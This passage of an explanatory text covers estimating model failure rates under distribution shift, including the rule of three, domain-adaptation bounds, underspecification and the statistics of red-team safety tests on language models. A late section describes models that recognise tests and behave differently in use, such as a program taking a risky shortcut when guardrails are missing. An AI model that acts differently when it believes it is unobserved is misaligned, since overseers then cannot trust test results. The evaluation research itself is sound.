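| Netherlands | 21 | 34 | 34 | No | 0.55 |
| Germany | 2 | 45 | 33 | Yes | 1.35 |
| Netherlands | 14 | 51 | 33 | No | 0.70 |
| Germany | 5 | 27 | 27 | Yes | 1.65 |
| Netherlands | 11 | 38 | 33 | No | 0.75 |

If the model now gets the two Germans and the first Dutch customer right, its estimated accuracy is

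(0.55 + 1.35 + 1.65)/5 = 71%,

compared with 60% without the weights.

The researchers tested this on real data sets whose populations differed, after adding faults to the data. These are the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for faults that removed values.

| Data | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Both changes reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
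| Twelve tasks from a public benchmark | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Subscription renewals | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The new method came first in all three rows, but its lead on loan defaults was tiny, and its F1 estimates on that data set were slightly worse than assuming no change. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers supplied it with an exact list of the faults they had added. In a further experiment with four faults at once, its errors grew as the researchers left more of them off the list.

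The same procedure can show which fault is worth repairing. An engineer runs the model on the labelled data with all the current faults, then again with one fault removed, and compares the scores. In a simulated 12-week trial on the subscription data, a failed link to customer profiles affected many people in week 6, but repairing it would have gained little. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening records would have lowered the F1 score. Ranking faults by the amount of data they affected would therefore have been a poor way to choose which to repair.

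In week 8 of the trial, the model's performance fell sharply and the method didn't detect it. Performance fell even without the added faults, and the share of customers who left had nearly doubled since the week before. The researchers didn't establish the cause. Weighting by country or activity assumes that similar customers still behave the same way, so if they had all become more likely to leave, estimates based on the old labels would have been wrong.

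## What test results can imply about untested inputs

A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure may still fail on the next input. How often it could fail depends on how the tester chose the test inputs and how inputs in use differ from them. If the tester can put limits on that difference, a short calculation gives a limit on the failure rate in use, which no number of tests can give on their own.

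### Zero failures in n tests

Let p be the probability that the model fails on a random input from the test distribution. If the n test inputs are independent, the model passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%.

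A tester who allows no failures will reject many good systems. A system has to pass 3,000 tests in a row to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A system that fails on 1 in 2,000 inputs has half that failure rate, but it has only a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

Sampling alone is an impractical way to confirm very low failure rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that confirming a rate of one failure in a billion takes 3 billion tests without a failure, or 95 years at one test a second. The calculation assumes that the tester knows the exact distribution of inputs in use and draws the tests from it.

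### From the test distribution to use

The distribution of inputs in use usually differs from the test distribution. Let e be the share of inputs in use that lie outside the support of the test distribution. Suppose each of the other inputs is at most W times as likely in use as in the tests, so that W is an upper bound on the density ratio for those inputs.

The failure rate in use is

(1 − e) × (failure rate on covered inputs) + e × (failure rate on the rest).

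Moving from testing to use can multiply the weight of any covered failure by at most W, so the first failure rate is at most W times the rate in the tests. The second can't exceed 100%. Therefore

failure rate in use ≤ (1 − e) × W × (test failure rate) + e.

With 3,000 clean tests, W = 5 and e = 2%, the bound is

0.98 × 5 × 0.1% + 2% = 2.49%.

The unseen 2% of inputs contributes four fifths of this. The next table changes one thing at a time.

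| Change | Bound on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| None | 2.49% |
| 30,000 clean tests instead of 3,000 | 2.05% |
| Covered inputs equally likely in testing and use (W = 1) | 2.10% |
| Unseen share of 1% instead of 2% | 1.50% |
| Good reason to think the model fails on at most 10% of unseen inputs | 0.69% |

Halving the unseen share improves the bound more than running ten times as many tests of the same kind does. Even infinitely many such tests would leave the bound at 2%.

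The tester has to justify both W and e. Suppose 10% of a driving system's tests were at night, but half of its covered trips in use are, so the ratio for night trips is 5. The 300 failure-free night tests limit the failure rate at night to 1%. Since half the trips are at night, night failures can add at most 0.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which equals 5 × 0.1%. But W = 5 holds only if the night tests resemble night trips in every way that affects failures. If rain fell during 1% of the night tests and falls on 20% of night trips, the ratio for rainy nights is 100.

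Engineers who test protection systems, such as those that shut down a plant in an emergency, have a similar problem. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) derive a bound for cases where the mix of demands in testing differs from the mix in operation.

The tester can estimate e without labels by sampling inputs from use. If 150 random inputs are all covered, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2% on the unseen share. However, two separate 95% bounds hold together with only 90% confidence. For 95% confidence in both together, the tester needs 97.5% for each, which replaces 3/n with 3.7/n. Somebody also has to decide whether each input is covered, and that decision can depend heavily on the description, as it did with the withheld materials. A sample of last year's inputs also doesn't limit next year's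 unseen share.

### A bound that compares only what matters to the model

W can be enormous even for a harmless shift, such as a new tissue stain that leaves tumours as easy to recognise as before. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, therefore compare two distributions only in ways that affect a chosen class of classifiers, such as all linear ones. For any classifier in the class,

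new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ.

- The old error is the classifier's error rate on the original distribution, which labelled test data can estimate.
- The divergence d compares how often two classifiers in the class disagree on original inputs and on new ones. It's twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. Estimating it takes inputs from both distributions but no labels.
- λ is the lowest total that any single classifier in the class can achieve when one adds its error rates on the original and new data.

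To prove this, let h be the classifier in question and h* the one that achieves λ. On new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on new data than on the original data, and on the original data they disagree only where one of them is wrong. The error of h on new data is therefore at most its error on the original data plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s error rates on the original and new data. If the original error is 5%, ½d is 8% and λ is 3%, the new error is at most 16%.

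Nobody can measure λ without labels from the new distribution. In the earlier example, cats and dogs swap names and their pictures stay the same. For a classifier that was perfect before the swap, the old error and d are both zero. But every classifier is now wrong on the pictures it used to get right and right on the others, so λ is 1 and the bound is 100%. A tester without new labels would see only the two zeros and might expect a perfect score.

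Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in many applications. For example, a spam filter trained on one person's email will probably work on another's because people generally agree on what spam is. That assumption is reasonable, but unlabelled email can't confirm it because it doesn't include people's judgements of what is spam.

The divergence is also expensive to estimate. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the published theorem adds

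4 √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m],

where v measures how flexible the class is (its VC dimension) and δ is the accepted chance of error. Linear classifiers with 10 features have v = 11. For 95% confidence, 100,000 inputs from each distribution still add 21 percentage points to the bound. A class with v of a million would need nearly 700 million from each before this term fell below 100%. For large neural networks, the bound is more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for calculating a limit.

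Many training methods try to reduce d by making a network's features similar on old and new data. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that these methods also implicitly change λ. This is consistent with the earlier result on satellite images, where matching the features mostly replaced one source of loss with another.

### Two worlds with the same data

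Garg and colleagues proved that without assumptions about the shift, a model's accuracy on new data can't be determined from labelled original data and unlabelled new data. The same data can be consistent with different correct labels for the new inputs, and the model's accuracy depends on which labels are correct.

A program diagnoses everyone who has a certain symptom as ill. Out of 1,000 patients at a clinic, 170 used to have the symptom, and now 450 do. Two different changes could explain the increase. The disease may have spread, while the symptom remains as common as before among ill people and among healthy people (label shift). Or a poster campaign may have brought in more people with the symptom, who are as likely to be ill as patients with the symptom were before (covariate shift).

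| Per 1,000 patients | Before | World 1: the disease spread | World 2: the posters worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom, ill | 80 | 400 | 212 |
| Symptom, healthy | 90 | 50 | 238 |
| No symptom, ill | 20 | 100 | 13 |
| No symptom, healthy | 810 | 450 | 537 |
| Accuracy of the program | 89% | 85% | 75% |

Both worlds have the same old labelled data and the same new unlabelled data, with 450 patients who have the symptom and 550 who don't. Any method that uses only these data, including thresholded confidence, must give the same estimate in both worlds. The true accuracies are 10 points apart, so the estimate is off by at least 5 points in one of the worlds. More unlabelled patients wouldn't help, because the two worlds would still produce the same data.

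If the tester knows which kind of shift occurred, they can estimate accuracy on the new inputs by reweighting the old results, by input under covariate shift and by answer under label shift. Garg and colleagues show that, for arbitrary classifiers, this accuracy can be determined if and only if the assumptions leave only one possible relation between the new inputs and their answers. A few labels would also help. In the first world 89% of the patients with the symptom are ill, and in the second 47% are, so properly diagnosing 20 of these patients would usually show which world it is.

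For patients whose characteristics never occurred together in the old population, the program's accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%, even if we know the kind of shift.

### Equal test scores and different models

Even when the relation between inputs and answers is fixed, many models may fit the training data, agreeing on familiar inputs but disagreeing elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

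One study trained the same image network, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the network's initial weights. It then tested all 50 networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the most severely damaged pictures from ImageNet-C, and ObjectNet.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
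| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. With 50,000 test pictures, sampling error is far too small to explain this. Choosing the network with the best accuracy on ordinary pictures wouldn't have helped much, because that accuracy had no detectable correlation with accuracy on any kind of damaged picture.

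The team found the same problem in a model for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal images. Ten versions differed only in the random starting point of their final training. Their AUC varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The standard set had 3,712 images and the new camera only 287, but the researchers found that sample size was unlikely to explain the greater variation (p = 0.007). Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

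These networks are old, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models. But whatever a model's age, if a shortcut and the intended rule give the same answers on every available example, the data can't determine which one the model learns.

A practical check is to train several versions of a model and compare their answers on a new kind of input. If they disagree, the training data didn't determine the answer, and at least one version must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because all the versions can rely on the same shortcut, as the hair-colour models did.

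### Assumptions that allow extrapolation

People make successful predictions about conditions they have never observed. Engineers, for example, design bridges for loads that no bridge of that design has carried. These predictions rely on knowledge that isn't in the test results, and each kind of knowledge comes with its own assumptions.

The simplest is smoothness. If a model's error can grow by at most L per unit of distance, then

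error at a new input ≤ error at a tested input + L × distance between them.

Suppose a model of electricity demand was trained on days between 0 and 30 °C. If its error is 2% at 30 °C and can grow by at most half a percentage point per degree, its error at 38 °C is at most 6%. But data from cooler days can't establish that this limit holds above 30 °C. If many people switch on air conditioners at 32 °C, demand could jump, and the model's error could grow faster than the limit allows.

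Known physics can give a better reason to extrapolate. The same equations of motion apply to a breeze and a Category 5 cyclone, so a physical weather model depends less on examples of strong storms than the networks trained without them did. This assumes that the equations and the approximations built around them still hold in the new conditions, and that the constants have been measured.

D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic to show how widely forecasts can vary when a model's equations are right but its constants are unknown. In their standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.2 a day, but 30% of the population is infected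 at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. Medical data on how long patients stay infectious would distinguish the two cases.

Causal knowledge can justify ignoring some changes in the inputs. An animal's shape indicates its species on any background, so a classifier should work in a new place if it uses only the shape, rather than the background as a shortcut, and if the new place has no unfamiliar species of similar shape.

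For conventional software, a mathematical proof can cover most of the input range. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program that has been proved correct except in a region that contains a share w of the inputs. If the program fails with probability p on inputs from that region, its overall failure rate is w × p. Suppose w is 1 in 1,000 and the target is one failure in a billion. Then p must be below one in a million, and showing this takes 3 million tests without a failure inside the region, instead of 3 billion overall. The proof does not establish how common the region is, so w must come from knowledge of the inputs in use.

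### Clean safety tests of language models

Developers often test whether a language model will produce harmful output, such as instructions for making a weapon. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make it do so. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule of three to such tests. If a model produces no harmful output on the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public test set, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%, or 1 in 174.

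The table gives the chance that a model with a given true harm rate passes with no harmful outputs. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts | Prompts needed to keep the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
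| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

AdvBench is large enough to detect a harm rate of 1 in 100 but far too small to reliably detect a rate of 1 in 100,000. Even at that lower rate, a service that received 10 million requests like AdvBench's a day would produce 100 harmful answers daily.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the harm rate is either p or half of p. The clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of

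[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts, the factor is about 14 for p = 1 in 100, but only 1.3 for p = 1 in 1,000 and 1.03 for p = 1 in 10,000. These factors compare each rate with half that rate. If the alternative to a rate of 1 in 1,000 is instead no harm at all, the factor rises from 1.3 to 1.7, which is still weak evidence.

A skilled attack can provide far more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of 9. Achieving the same shift with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a rate of 1 in 1,000. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence. Testers can measure how well a campaign detects unsafe models by trying it on a model that they know has the dangerous ability. According to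 Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the campaign's success rate against them.

All these figures assume roughly independent trials, and prompts in a test set are often variations on a few templates. If they come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, a common correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent prompts. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate for rare events. A campaign in which an expert adapts each prompt to the last answer counts as one trial. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) instead describes a method in which an assessor states how strongly they doubt that the tests are independent.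 The method then finds the lowest confidence in the system that is consistent with those doubts.

A harm rate also depends on whether testers count prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model that gave harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so 4 of 328 is a harm rate per prompt. A user receives one response at a time, and readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published count.

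Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that may gain from demand for stricter testing. But the calculations are easy to check, and the paper rejects the view that safety tests are worthless. The harm rates in the table are assumed, not measured on any current model.

A clean result also applies only to the distribution of prompts the test drew from. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real requests from ordinary users. The average similarity was about 0.18 between prompts within the test sets and about 0.06 between test prompts and real requests. This gap is expected, since few people ask a chatbot for help with a crime. The tests may be much more similar to real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests. Without one, nobody can put a well-supported limit on W or e for real attackers, the users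 who matter most.

### Models that can recognise a test

The bound for use assumes that a model treats an input the same way in testing and in use. A model may behave differently if something indicates that it's being tested, such as an unusual prompt style or artificial-looking files in a simulated office.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version of the problem. The argument has three assumptions:

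1. Testers observe the model in a finite set of situations.
2. The model's behaviour can depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested.
3. Two possible models behave identically in all the tested situations but differently in others.

No test that uses only those situations can tell the two models apart, however many times it is repeated. The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem doesn't show that any real model behaves this way. Santos-Grueiro describes it as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. Still, it rules out the common inference that a model will behave well everywhere just because it behaves well in tests.

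For example, a program might have to cross a grid without stepping on lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half the layouts in use do. One program avoids lava everywhere. Another learned to follow guardrails and makes mistakes when they are missing. A third takes a risky shortcut whenever there are few guardrails, because its goal is to save steps. All three can pass every test. The second fails by accident and the third because of its goal, but their behaviour during the tests does not show the difference.

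The paper also limits how much behaviour can change. Let I be the information, in natural units, that the model's observations carry about whether it's being tested. If tests and use are equally common, the probability of any kind of action can differ between them by at most

√(2I).

Suppose the model's only clue lets it guess correctly 60% of the time whether it is being tested. Then I is about 0.02, and the probability of a harmful action can be at most 20 percentage points higher in use than in tests. This bound is far too loose to certify that a harm is rare. The model's observations also include the prompts, so unusual test prompts may reveal with certainty that it is being tested.

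Making tests harder to recognise therefore helps. If testers drew inputs at random from real use, the inputs would contain no clue that they were tests, W would be 1 and e would be 0, so the rule of three would apply directly. This isn't always possible. For example, testers can't let a model carry out a real cyberattack to see whether it would. They can look for other evidence, such as the model's internal activity, but Santos-Grueiro notes that researchers still can't reliably connect internal features to good behaviour across situations.

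### What a complete claim names

In automated driving, a vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it's meant to drive, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that this domain is part of any claim about the vehicle's safety, not a qualification to add afterwards.

California has published how often human drivers took over from automated cars during road tests. Developers chose their own routes and conditions, so a company that tested on quiet roads could report fewer takeovers than one with a better car. US crash reports count crashes but not the miles driven, so they can't give a crash rate. One study that included mileage compared 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with human driving. Even that distance is short for measuring rare events. If no event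 of some kind had occurred in those miles, the rule of three would limit its rate to about 1 in 2.4 million miles. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100 million would take 300 million miles without such an event.

A list of permitted conditions doesn't show how common each one is. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes giving each class of conditions a probability and reweighting existing test results to match those probabilities. If a vehicle fails on 0.1% of day trips and 0.5% of night trips, and 10% of its test trips were at night, its failure rate in the tests is 0.14%. If half of its trips in actual use are at night, the reweighted rate is 0.3%.

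Restricting use is another way to lower the unseen share. Suppose that 2% of a shuttle's trips would run into conditions outside its domain, and the shuttle detects nine in ten of these and stops safely in time. The unseen share falls from 2% to 0.2%. With 3,000 clean tests and W = 5 as before, the bound falls from 2.49% to

0.998 × 5 × 0.1% + 0.2% = 0.70%.

A complete claim about this invented shuttle would name the following.

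| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Trips that passengers request in one named district next year |
| Conditions | Roads with limits up to 50 km/h, by day or night, dry or in light rain |
| Loss | 1 if the shuttle hits something or a human has to take over, otherwise 0 |
| Statistic | A 95% upper bound of 0.70% on the share of trips with a loss, given W = 5 |
| Unseen share | At most 0.2% of trips, in conditions that the shuttle fails to recognise as outside its domain |

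Of the numbers used to calculate the 0.70%, the test trips support only the failure rate of at most 0.1%. W comes from a forecast of when people will travel, and the unseen share comes from weather records and trials of the shuttle's detector. A new night timetable or a snowy winter could therefore make the claim false even if all 3,000 test results were correct.
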